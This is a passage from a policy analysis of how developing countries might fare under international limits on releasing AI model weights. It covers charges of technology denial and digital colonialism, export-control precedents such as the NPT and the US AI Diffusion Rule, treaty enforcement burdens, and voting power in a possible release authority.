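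The two policies can coexist as long as Chinese officials keep granting the automatic licences promised for open releases. Homeland Security Newswire also finds that parts of the Chinese state have taken different approaches. Xi has encouraged open source without conditions, the planning ministry has linked sharing to systems for checking compliance, and the standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

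BRICS works by consensus, so China can keep criticism of its own licences out of a joint declaration. An Indian company that lost access to a new DeepSeek model would probably have to rely on its own government to complain. The G77 has a similar difficulty when it issues statements jointly with China. If these groups never object to Chinese controls, that will not mean their members accept the controls.

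### What a joint statement reveals about its members

A joint statement is good evidence of demands that many governments share and repeat, such as finance and capacity building. It is much weaker evidence of members' views on release limits, because no government is known to have proposed a specific limit to the G77, BRICS or the AU. Members have therefore not had to decide which models they would give up or what they would want in return.

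Signing an international declaration on AI may commit a government to very little, as the February summit in New Delhi shows. The United States was among the 86 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). On the last day of the summit, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI". If the United States could do both within days, a developing country could praise open models in a BRICS statement and later accept a limit on the most dangerous ones.

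Climate negotiations are a closer comparison for the G77. Its members have long agreed that rich countries should provide money and technology, but small island states have pressed for rapid cuts in fossil fuels while oil exporters have resisted them. Restrictions on open-weight AI might similarly divide countries that have developers from those that do not, or countries that trust a particular supplier from those that do not.

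Governments' spending and concessions are usually better evidence of what they want than their joint statements. India is spending money on its own models, so it is unlikely to accept a body that could stop their release without giving India a vote. The UAE's deal with Washington shows that it will accept some restrictions in exchange for enough technology. Brazil's and Togo's membership of WAICO is harder to interpret, because neither had to give up access to any model to join.

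## Is the charge of technology denial or digital colonialism justified?

Opponents of technology controls often make two accusations together. Technology denial is the charge that states with a technology use security controls to keep others from acquiring it, which preserves their lead. Digital colonialism is the charge that foreign companies take data, labour and resources from poorer countries, keep most of the value, and set the terms on which people there can use the resulting products.

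Past export controls give developing countries good reason to suspect technology denial, and today's AI market has many of the features that critics of digital colonialism describe. But a release authority does not exist yet, and whether either charge would fit one depends largely on what producers could still do with the models the authority refused to release.

### What the accusers say

Governments have made the charge of technology denial most formally in a series of China-sponsored UN resolutions. In the General Assembly's 2024 resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, they noted with concern "undue and increasing restrictions on exports to Member States, especially developing countries". They objected in particular to states using non-proliferation arrangements to impose unilateral measures that break international law.

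That resolution does not mention AI. But when the Assembly adopted the fourth in the series in December 2026, China's foreign ministry linked it to AI and the widening technology gap between North and South. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned the abuse of export controls to build a "technology iron curtain", according to the state news agency Xinhua.

Russia made a similar charge about AI in November 2026, when it proposed a resolution on keeping a handful of companies and states from monopolising the technology. The Assembly's economic committee adopted it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. More governments opposed the text or abstained than supported it. Some may have objected to Russia more than to the wording, but the Assembly had adopted all four of its earlier texts on open AI without a vote.

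Scholars and campaigners have developed the colonialism charge further than governments have. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) summarises it as companies from the Global North mining the South's data and resources with minimal local benefit. The paper cites a 2019 article by Michael Kwet, who applied the idea to American technology companies.

Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made the charge at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) condemns the underpaid work of training AI and the use of the South's minerals, land, energy and water. It also claims that a few American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. Epoch AI's figures for GPU clusters are close to this, but they count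 clusters by location rather than owner.

The two charges can lead to opposite policies. A government worried about technology denial wants more foreign technology on easier terms, while a campaigner worried about digital colonialism may see a free Chinese model on Chinese cloud servers as another form of dependence. The networks' five main demands include publicly owned computing power and an end to "AI extractivism", but not open weights. Effoduh and colleagues, however, propose open-weight models as one remedy, along with phased access to computing power and a stronger role in standards bodies.

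Open weights can return some of the value that companies take. If a company trains a model on Nigerian news sites and publishes the weights, Nigerians can adapt the model and build businesses on it. If the company sells access only through an API, they pay for a product made partly from their own writing. Restrictions on open release would leave more models available only through an API. But publishing weights doesn't raise the pay of the people who label data for these companies. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyans labelling abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour.

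### The nuclear bargain

Much of the argument about technology denial comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

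Many developing countries believe they have received less than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on export rules among themselves. Importing countries had no vote on those rules, even though the rules could block purchases that Article IV seemed to protect.

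Progress on disarmament has also disappointed them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus. In October, 150 countries backed a Japanese-led resolution urging the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports. The United States and France abstained, and China and Russia voted against it.

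The 2024 resolution on peaceful uses repeats the language of Article IV of the NPT almost word for word but applies it to technology in general. By the same logic, producer states that kept frontier weights private would have to share the civilian benefits of those models with everyone else and accept some limits on themselves. Restrictions on release that included neither obligation would be harsher than the NPT.

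Such a bargain would be harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, but an authority could not reliably separate a model's peaceful abilities from its dangerous ones before handing over the weights.

### India's supercomputer and rocket engines

In the 1980s India wanted to buy an American supercomputer, the Cray X-MP/24, to forecast the weather. The United States worried that Indian scientists would also use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so it approved only a less powerful version. In 1988 India set up its own centre for advanced computing, which completed the PARAM 8000 supercomputer in 1991. The centre's engineers got around the refusal partly by linking many small British-designed processors, which they could still buy.

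The dispute over rocket engines delayed India for much longer. In 1991 the Indian space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, from the Russian company Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make them. The United States said the deal broke international guidelines on missile exports and imposed sanctions on both organisations in 1992. The following year Russia cancelled the technology transfer but agreed to sell finished engines. India did not successfully fly a cryogenic engine of its own until January 2014.

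American officials had a better security argument about the supercomputer than about the cryogenic engines. The computer was meant for weather forecasting, but India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the officials' concern had some basis. Cryogenic engines make poor missile engines because liquid hydrogen has to be kept extremely cold and is usually loaded shortly before launch. American and European companies had also offered India engines at higher prices, so Indians had reason to suspect a commercial motive. But the United States may have been both protecting its companies and trying to stop the spread of missiles.

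Both refusals only delayed India, which could turn to a large space agency and thousands of engineers. A less developed country might never have caught up. Togo, for example, could not train a substitute for a frontier model in twenty years without a great deal of foreign help.

### How countries voted on "peaceful uses"

Support for China's resolutions has grown. The UN General Assembly adopted the first by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, on 24 December 2021, and the third by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions, on 2 December 2024, according to its voting record. Part of the increase came from turnout, as 19 more countries took part in 2024, but the share voting yes also rose from 48% to 58%. China's foreign ministry described the December 2026 result as another large majority.

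Few countries have been willing to sponsor resolutions that make this charge. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors for the first one, including China. The 2024 version had 35, while China's resolution on AI capacity building that year had more than 140. Most of the additional sponsors evidently found it easier to support training and investment than to accuse other countries of unfair export controls.

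The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which prepared the 2024 text, also voted separately on the paragraph about "undue and increasing restrictions". The table shows seven countries' votes, taken from the committee's report.

| Country | Paragraph on export restrictions | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes |
| Togo | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Abstained | Yes |
| Singapore | Abstained | Yes |
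| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | Yes |
| Chile | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | No | Abstained |

India's vote is the most surprising, given its history, and India may still resent how others treated it. One likely reason for the vote is that India now helps run some of the export controls it used to criticise. It has joined several of the groups that coordinate such controls, including the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016 and the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017. Relations with China probably mattered too, since China has opposed India's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

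Brazil, Singapore and the UAE endorsed cooperation on peaceful uses of technology but not China's complaint about restrictions. Their votes show that a developing country can want better access to technology without supporting China's accusation. However, the votes concerned technology in general, so they don't show how these countries would vote on open-weight AI.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to sorting the whole world by access to AI on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and put new controls on the weights of the most advanced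 closed models. Exceptions divided countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Nigeria and Singapore | A national cap of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, or equivalent, through 2027, with exceptions |
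| 3 | Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Haiti and Sudan | Almost none |

None of the 18 in the top tier belongs to the G77, so a Nigerian company and a British one with identical plans and security could have faced different limits. American officials feared that companies in other countries would pass chips on to China, but that risk varies widely within a group as large as the second tier.

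The national cap would mainly have affected countries planning very large data centres, such as India and the UAE. Customers in most countries could have ordered up to about 1,700 H100s a year without those chips counting towards the cap. In an estimate for training a model of Latam-GPT's size from scratch, Florez assumed only 128 similar chips. A lack of money and electricity would have limited most developing countries more than the American cap.

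The rule exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the new control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", and it applied only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt. BIS reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. A health ministry could therefore have kept downloading Llama, and it could also have used closed models through an API.

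The rule's main requirements never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of them. On 13 May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials were to stop enforcing it, and the bureau would issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

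The rule supports the charge of technology denial on chips, because it ranked countries largely by their relations with Washington. It is evidence against the charge on open weights, because BIS considered restricting them and chose not to. The June 2026 order to withdraw Anthropic's newest models was closer to denial in one respect, because Washington targeted foreigners without publishing any criteria.

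### Would the charge fit a release authority?

Unlike these earlier controls, a release authority would keep weights from the public in every country. If it refused to release a model, neither a hospital in Portugal nor one in Nigeria could download it. This makes the rule less discriminatory than the American tiers, but the Nigerian hospital would still be at a disadvantage because the Portuguese one could more easily afford a commercial service or rely on European developers.

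The more serious inequality would be between the developer and everyone else. If the authority decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, its developer could still use it to write software, do research and train better models, and could charge for API access. A ban on publication would therefore do OpenAI almost no harm, while an Indian start-up might depend on publishing to attract users.

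Defenders of the authority can reply that a company can police how people use its API but not how they use published weights. That reply is much weaker if the company doesn't control misuse of its API. If the authority refused publication because a model could be used to attack networks, and the developer then sold the same ability to any paying customer, the refusal would protect the developer's revenue more than the public.

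To bind producers equally, the authority would therefore have to do more than apply one rule to publication. It could require a developer to remove the dangerous ability from its public service, or to limit its own use of the model to purposes the authority had checked. Either requirement would burden the developer, so imposing it would be good evidence of the authority's motives.

Published tests would also weaken the charge. If the authority announced in advance which abilities would lead to a refusal, and outside laboratories could repeat the tests, a country could check whether its developers were treated the same as American ones. Publishing the full tests is not always safe, because some questions about biological weapons would help an attacker. The authority could publish the method and the passing standard, and let accredited testers from several countries see the questions.

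Whether the charge is justified also depends on how many models the authority refuses. It would be hard to accuse it of a general policy of denial if it refused three models a year, all far too large for a ministry to run. But if it refused every new base model above 20 billion parameters, it could block the next version of SEA-LION, whatever its stated intentions.

China's resolutions contain a standard that supporters of an authority could use. In the 2024 text, the Assembly said that proliferation concerns are best addressed through "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". It also accepted that nobody should abuse the right to peaceful uses for proliferation. An authority created by treaty and open to every state could meet that standard, but if the United States and China negotiated matching rules between themselves, those rules would not.

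#### Developing countries also bear the harm

Supporters of a limit can also point out that catastrophic misuse of AI could harm developing countries too. Denying a country something dangerous to everyone, including its own people, is different from denying it a rocket engine for launching satellites.

This answer works only for models that add substantially to the danger, and even then states and companies can use a real danger to justify a rule that suits them. Incumbents' profits alone do not prove the charge, because almost any limit on free competitors would benefit companies that sell access. A government could reasonably accept a rule that made OpenAI richer if it also made a pandemic much less likely. Its objection would be strongest if another rule could give the same protection with less benefit to the incumbents, for example by allowing publication once defences had improved.

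### Who gains from each position

Companies that sell closed models gain when fewer strong models are free. Anthropic supported the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 and wanted parts of it tightened. Nvidia, whose chip sales the rule would have reduced, called it misguided. Both positions matched the companies' commercial interests, though Anthropic has also warned about AI risks since it was founded.

Businesses also profit from openness, including Chinese companies that sell cloud services alongside free weights and Nvidia, which can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model. At India's AI summit in February 2026, Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source AI, argued that only open-source models would give the Global South "a fighting chance". According to Computer Weekly, she also called for stronger competition law to keep a few large companies from monopolising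 the servers that host open models. Mozilla would gain from both, but the second matters to developing countries because free weights do little to reduce dependence if only a few foreign companies can run them.

American opponents of export controls often want to sell more to developing countries. From the New World, a US newsletter, criticised the AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, mainly because it could let China take the market. Training a model is expensive and running it is comparatively cheap, so a company with more customers can spread the training cost further. The newsletter praised the exemption for open models because they are available, customisable and cheap.

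It also argued that American companies need users in places such as Nairobi, Jakarta and Bogotá because their feedback improves the models. Critics of digital colonialism would probably see this as the extraction they oppose. Whether the exchange is good for Kenyans depends on how well the improved model serves them, what it costs and who owns the data. More access for American companies would therefore answer the charge of technology denial but strengthen the charge of colonialism.

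China benefits from making the denial charge. It puts the United States on the defensive, appeals to governments that China wants as partners, and helps Chinese companies present free models as an alternative to American restrictions. The business news outlet Yicai reported that China's foreign ministry said the 2026 resolution urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. The committee passed the resolution on 31 October, Beijing time, just over two weeks after China published its own draft licence rules for large models. The draft did, however, promise automatic licences for open releases.

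The charge of technology denial can be true even when the country making it has something to gain. Such denial set India's rocket programme back by years, whether or not China now benefits from citing it. Still, developing countries should judge Chinese controls by the same standard as American ones, particularly since more of the open-weight models they use come from China.

### Facts that would confirm or defeat the charge

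A real authority's rules and decisions would be much better evidence of its motives than its statements about safety or fairness, which it would make whatever its motives were.

| What to check | Would support the charge | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Producer states or their companies alone | States that import AI share the decision |
| What happens to a refused model | The developer sells the dangerous ability through an API | The developer must also restrict it in its own service |
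| Grounds for refusal | Nationality, popularity or secret criteria | Tests announced in advance that outsiders can repeat |
| Treatment of developers | An Indian model is refused with scores that an American one passed | The same scores lead to the same decision |
| Scope | Most useful new base models | A few models with serious, demonstrated dangers |
| Duration | Refusals remain after the danger has passed | The authority reviews refusals and reverses some |

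An authority's motives would be clearest in its decisions on models whose commercial threat doesn't match their danger. A cheap model that translates Hausa better than any paid service would threaten companies' sales but not public safety. A small model trained for dangerous biology might have almost no commercial value. An authority concerned with safety would approve the translation model and refuse the biology model, while one that mainly protected incumbent companies would be tempted to do the reverse.

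A single bad decision could be a mistake, so observers would need to compare several decisions to judge the charge. They could do this only if the authority published its reasons and test results, including those for models it approved. If it kept these secret, developing countries could not prove the charge, but they would also have little reason to believe the authority if it said the charge was false.

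Assessing the colonialism charge would require different evidence, because even a fair authority would not control who owns data centres or what data workers earn. It would be useful to compare what a country paid for API access with what its own companies earned from AI, before and after the limit. If payments abroad rose because local businesses had lost their open base models, the authority would have deepened the dependence that the Global South Alliance and others describe, even if safety concerns justified every refusal.

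## What would enforcement demand of developing-country governments?

Most developing-country governments would have very little to do under a release limit as long as developers kept the weights that an authority refused to let them release. The United States and China host almost all the companies that the authority would need to supervise. But someone could steal or leak a model's weights, or the authority could approve a release and later discover that the model was dangerous. Every government would then have to help control the copies.

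### From the developer to the user

Suppose an authority refuses to let an American company publish a model, but someone leaks the weights. A copy appears on a hosting site, and a company in Lagos downloads it. The table shows who could have stopped this and where.

| Point in the chain | Who could act | What they could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The producer state | Forbid publication and require protection against theft | No use after a leak |
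| Hosting site | The state where the site is based | Order the site to remove the files | Users can repost them or share them directly |
| Cloud provider | The provider's home state and the state with the servers | Make the provider close accounts that run the model | Customers can disguise or encrypt the files |
| Data centre | The state where it stands | Inspect the site and its records | Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it |
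| Border | Customs and telecoms regulators | Search drives and block websites | The files can cross by internet in many ways |
| End user | Police and courts | Seize computers and prosecute | A copy on an offline machine is very hard to find |

The developer is by far the easiest point to control. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how a single letter to Anthropic in June 2026 took two models offline worldwide, without any other government having to act. Producer states also have authority over the main hosting sites, since Hugging Face is American and Alibaba runs a large Chinese one, ModelScope.

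Model weights are much harder to control once copies spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them as a torrent, which lets users download a file from one another rather than a central site. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating.

Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, because monitoring models afterwards is so difficult.

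Inspecting large data centres would mainly catch people training models. Inspections limited to sites with more than 1,000 advanced chips would miss someone running a leaked model the size of Kimi K3 on 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends. Border checks would be even less effective, because even a 1.4 TB copy of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection in about 31 hours.

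### What a treaty might require of every member

No draft treaty on releasing model weights exists, so we can only infer governments' duties from the chain above and from arms treaties. The staff numbers below are assumptions for a small state with a few data centres and no frontier developer.

| Duty | What the state would have to do | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Define restricted models, ban their distribution and set penalties | 1 lawyer for a year |
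| Licensing office | Register developers and large data centres, and pass applications to the authority | 3 |
| Reports | Describe the country's laws, chips and cases each year | 1 |
| Inspection | Visit data centres and check their records | 4 |
| Takedown orders | Answer urgent requests and order local hosts to remove files | 3 |
| Prosecution | Gather digital evidence and take cases to court | 4 |

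Once the law was in place, the state would need 15 people to enforce it. At an assumed $30,000 per person a year, including equipment and travel, they would cost $450,000 a year, about four-fifths of the budget for Latam-GPT. Across all 134 members of the G77, the total would be about $60 million a year, which the producer states could easily afford if they agreed to pay.

Skilled people would be harder to find than money. Many African cybercrime units have fewer than ten officers, so a small state might need more staff for this treaty than it now has investigating fraud and ransomware. The same few engineers and investigators would probably do both jobs.

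Governments would have to do more than extend their existing AI laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence or national security recur in the countries it covers, and that unpublished rules often govern AI in those fields. Under such laws, a health ministry might have to delete a restricted model while the army could keep its copy.

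### How similar duties have worked

The closest precedent is resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) explains that it requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate laws". The Council asked for first reports within six months. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) reports that 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent one by August 2025.

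Almost every government can evidently write a report, but a report is poor evidence that a government enforces the law. The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* set no template, and governments may describe measures they only plan to take. By August 2025 the committee had received 539 reports, or about three per reporting state in 21 years.

States that struggled also got little help. The committee listed 33 requests from 24 states for help from donors, and another 11 states had asked the committee itself for help with reports or action plans. The committee invited every UN member and 39 organisations to update their offers of assistance, and two states and one organisation did so. The committee's first technical reference guide, which the UN's disarmament office calls a key milestone (UNODA, 2026), appeared more than 21 years after the resolution.

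Yearly reports are harder to keep up. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, must report their imports and exports by 31 May each year. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) found that only 61% of the 115 states that owed a report for 2025 had filed it by late August 2026. Twenty-two of 116 states had not even sent the initial report on their laws and controls.

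#### Lighter duties for states with little to control

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each of its 193 members, even those with no chemical industry, to pass criminal laws and set up a national authority. Around 2020, more than twenty years after the convention took effect, roughly two-fifths of members still had not passed laws covering all the basic points.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, detailed yearly declarations fall mainly to states with relevant chemicals or plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, lists 66 states that declared such activities by the 31 March 2026 deadline and six that reported having none that year (OPCW, 2026). A treaty on open-weight releases could likewise place most of its reporting duties on states with AI developers and large data centres.

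The IAEA's small quantities protocol is the best model for such an exemption. It spares about 100 states most routine reporting and inspection because they have very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. The original version, from the 1970s, left the agency with few ways to check that a state still qualified. Since 2005 the IAEA has asked states to accept a revised version that requires them to declare what they hold, give early notice of plans to build a facility and allow inspections. Saudi Arabia kept the original until 2024, while it built its first research reactor.

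An equivalent for AI might cover any state with no frontier developer and no data centre above 1,000 advanced chips. The state would send one short report a year and notify the authority before either condition changed. On the assumptions above, it would need one official instead of 15, at a cost of $30,000 a year instead of $450,000.

#### What happens to states that fall short

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks often respond by adding checks or avoiding customers there. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The estimate is uncertain because many listed countries have other economic problems, but even half that loss would far exceed the cost of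 a compliance office.

This kind of pressure changes laws. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They caution that the FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

The totals for resolution 1540 and the Arms Trade Treaty do not separate rich countries from poor ones, but the grey list gives some idea of which countries fall short. Of the 24 jurisdictions on it in June 2025, only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands were high-income. Nigeria stayed on the list for more than two and a half years, until October 2025. If a release authority rated countries similarly, most of those that failed would probably be developing countries, including many that had never hosted a dangerous model.

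### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole countries instead of individual companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that met an international standard and the ability to enforce them. Certified countries could ban imports of AI products whose supply chains included uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

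In one version of the standard, governments would license large data centres, companies that used a lot of compute for training, and models that took more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, from which CENIA and AI Singapore built regional models, each took more than six times that much. Trager and colleagues expected the threshold to need adjusting as training methods improved. But they also wanted regulators to require security measures against unauthorised copying and some kinds of fine-tuning, and developers who published a model's weights would find it very hard to comply.

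To help states with little capacity, the proposal would let a government ask the IAIO to monitor companies for it, so the government would not need its own technical agency. It would still have to impose any penalties itself. This option could remove most of the licensing and inspection work listed in the table of duties, but the government would remain responsible for legislation and prosecutions.

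Trager and colleagues draw on civil aviation, where the UN's aviation agency audits governments and helps them correct failures. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the government resolved a significant safety concern. However, the European Union kept Kyrgyz airlines on its list of banned carriers for years afterwards. AI certification might disappoint governments in the same way. Trager and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, so the United States could refuse to sell to Togo even if Togo met every standard.

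#### What life outside the system might look like

Suppose Togo failed to qualify for certification, and a company in Lomé built a farming app on an American model. On a strict reading of the proposal, a certified Ghana could ban the app because Togo was part of the app's supply chain. Togo exports little software, so it would lose little at first. The loss could grow as more companies used AI to design or ship ordinary goods, unless certified countries defined "AI product" narrowly.

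In a stronger version, a country would have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. Trager and colleagues like this because nobody would then need to organise punishment case by case. But if Togo were certified, its customs officers would have to work out whether foreign software contained a model from an uncertified country, which can be hard to tell. Even a model that Japan's government had helped fund turned out to be based on a DeepSeek model.

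Inspection would also be uneven. Trager and colleagues would leave the most advanced companies to their own national regulators so that trade secrets don't leak. American officials would supervise OpenAI, while IAIO staff might inspect a start-up in Lomé if Togo had no regulator able to.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a similar bargain for chips. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards, and they would have to keep track of their own chips. Such a rule might not affect a ministry that wanted a few servers, but a government planning a national data centre would have to join.

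### Would restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes warns that restriction without a supervised alternative would push some users into informal channels and others towards suppliers outside Western regulation.

Most of Gomes's evidence for the informal channels concerns things that people could already obtain. The smugglers he cites moved chips that were on sale, and the office workers used public tools. He also points to the more than two million public models on Hugging Face in 2025, which shows how much is available legally. None of this shows that people can obtain weights that a developer has never released.

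His comparison with encryption has the same weakness. Programmers anywhere could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but very few organisations could afford to recreate a frontier model.

The Llama leak is better evidence for Gomes's argument, since it involved weights and a formal limit on access. But Meta had already sent the files to outside researchers, any of whom could have copied them, and no similar public leak of a leading closed model is known. The leak is therefore stronger evidence of the risk of sharing weights with approved researchers than of the risk of keeping them on the developer's own servers.

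The displacement argument is most convincing against a ban on models that people already have. If an authority withdrew its approval for the model behind an AI assistant for nurses, the health ministry would have to shut the assistant down or break the law. Some clinics would probably keep using their copies secretly and stop reporting faults or asking for security fixes. A universal ban on possession would produce the unsupervised use that Gomes fears, including by public employees.

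His point about other suppliers does not depend on leaks. If a ministry replaced an American model with a Chinese one, American officials would have less influence over how the ministry used it, though the ministry might supervise the new model just as well.

Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and expects more use to stay visible if governments offer monitored cloud services at subsidised prices. He prefers chips that log large training runs and lose some of their abilities if their owners miss regular compliance checks. Regional bodies under the African Union, ASEAN (the Southeast Asian bloc) or Mercosur (the South American one) would do the verification, and small states would pool their experts. This could relieve national police of some work, but chips without these features would stay in use for years.

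### Producer states alone, or everyone?

Under a producer-only regime, states with frontier developers would license releases and protect the weights of models denied a license, while other states would have no duties. Togo, for example, would lose access to some future models but would not need an inspector or a new law. India and the UAE might start outside the regime and have to join once their developers reached its threshold.

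A company could try to avoid the restrictions by training its model in a country outside the regime. But frontier training takes thousands of chips, so governments could notice it much more easily than a download. If every state reported its large data centres, the regime would close most of this gap. A country with no such data centres could file a one-line report.

A universal regime would also cover hosting sites and users everywhere, which would matter most after a leak. But 190 national laws would not help police find a file on an offline computer, and experience with resolution 1540 suggests that many states would report on the laws long before they could enforce them. The most useful duties after a leak would also be among the cheapest. Each government could help other countries investigate attacks and name an official to answer takedown requests. Many countries can already prosecute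 hacking and fraud whatever software the offender used, so they would not need to criminalize possession of a model.

A small developing country would spend the least under a regime that left enforcement to the states producing the models and required only a short yearly report from other states. Its government might still hesitate, because producer states that did not need its help would have less reason to give it a vote.

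## What say would developing countries have in a release authority?

Members of a release authority would vote late in the process. By the time they decided whether a developer could publish a model's weights, somebody would already have chosen which models needed approval, who tested them and what the members could read. Influence over the authority would therefore depend on five powers:

- Writing the threshold. A state with no part in this could not keep the next base model for SEA-LION out of the process, however it voted later.
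- Choosing the evaluators. Testers decide which dangers to look for and in which languages. A team that works only in English could miss unsafe answers in Zulu.
- Seeing the evidence. Without the full test results, a member has to trust someone else's summary.
- Voting on a release.
- Appealing, if the rules give that right to governments as well as developers.

### A seat without staff

If the authority reviewed 20 models a year and an engineer needed two weeks to check the test results for each, the work would take one person 40 weeks, or about a full working year. A health ministry with two engineers would have to give up half its team for its government to cast informed votes.

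Repeating the tests would be much harder, because it takes hardware and access to the unreleased model. Brookings reports that a single Nvidia A100 chip cost 22% of annual GDP per person in South Africa and 75% in Kenya. It adds that visa rules and a lack of money keep African researchers out of the networks where safety specialists share their findings. A delegate who couldn't repeat the tests or consult those specialists would probably defer to an ally or the authority's own staff.

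UN members lose their vote in the General Assembly if they owe two years' contributions, and some states struggle to stay below that limit. On the day the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, it also noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get back below it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). A release authority that charged its members fees could leave the poorest without a vote.

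The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting after the Global Dialogue in July discussed what inclusion requires "beyond symbolic participation". Inclusion in a release authority would require at least a right to the full results some weeks before each vote, and money to pay people to read them.

### How existing bodies share power

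The table compares five bodies. Except where it gives another category, it counts G77 members and leaves out China, which is a producer state.

| Body | How it decides | Developing countries' share |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | One state, one vote; two-thirds majority for important questions | 132 of 193 votes (68%); the State of Palestine is a G77 member without a vote |
| IAEA Board of Governors | 13 designated and 22 elected members, with one vote each | 18 of 35 seats (51%) in 2025–26 |
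| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Votes depend mainly on each member's financial quota; the biggest decisions need 85% | Roughly 40% for all emerging and developing economies, including China and Russia |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts assess evidence and do not decide policy | At least 10 of 40 members |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Members agree on joint research and tests; no power over releases | 2 of the 10 founding members: Kenya and Singapore |

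The G77 could win any General Assembly vote without China if its members voted together. They could therefore create a body, but they could not make a producer state obey it. The Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2 over American objections, which was possible because the panel only gives advice. A release authority would need the US government to enforce its refusals against American companies.

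The IMF gives its largest contributors the most votes. The United States has about 16.5% of them, enough to block any decision that needs 85%, and it has a similar veto over changes to the World Bank's founding rules. Most developing countries share an IMF executive director with several other countries, and that director has to cast all their votes the same way. If an AI authority weighted votes by computing power instead of money, the United States and China would together have most of the votes.

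#### The IAEA's unequal seats

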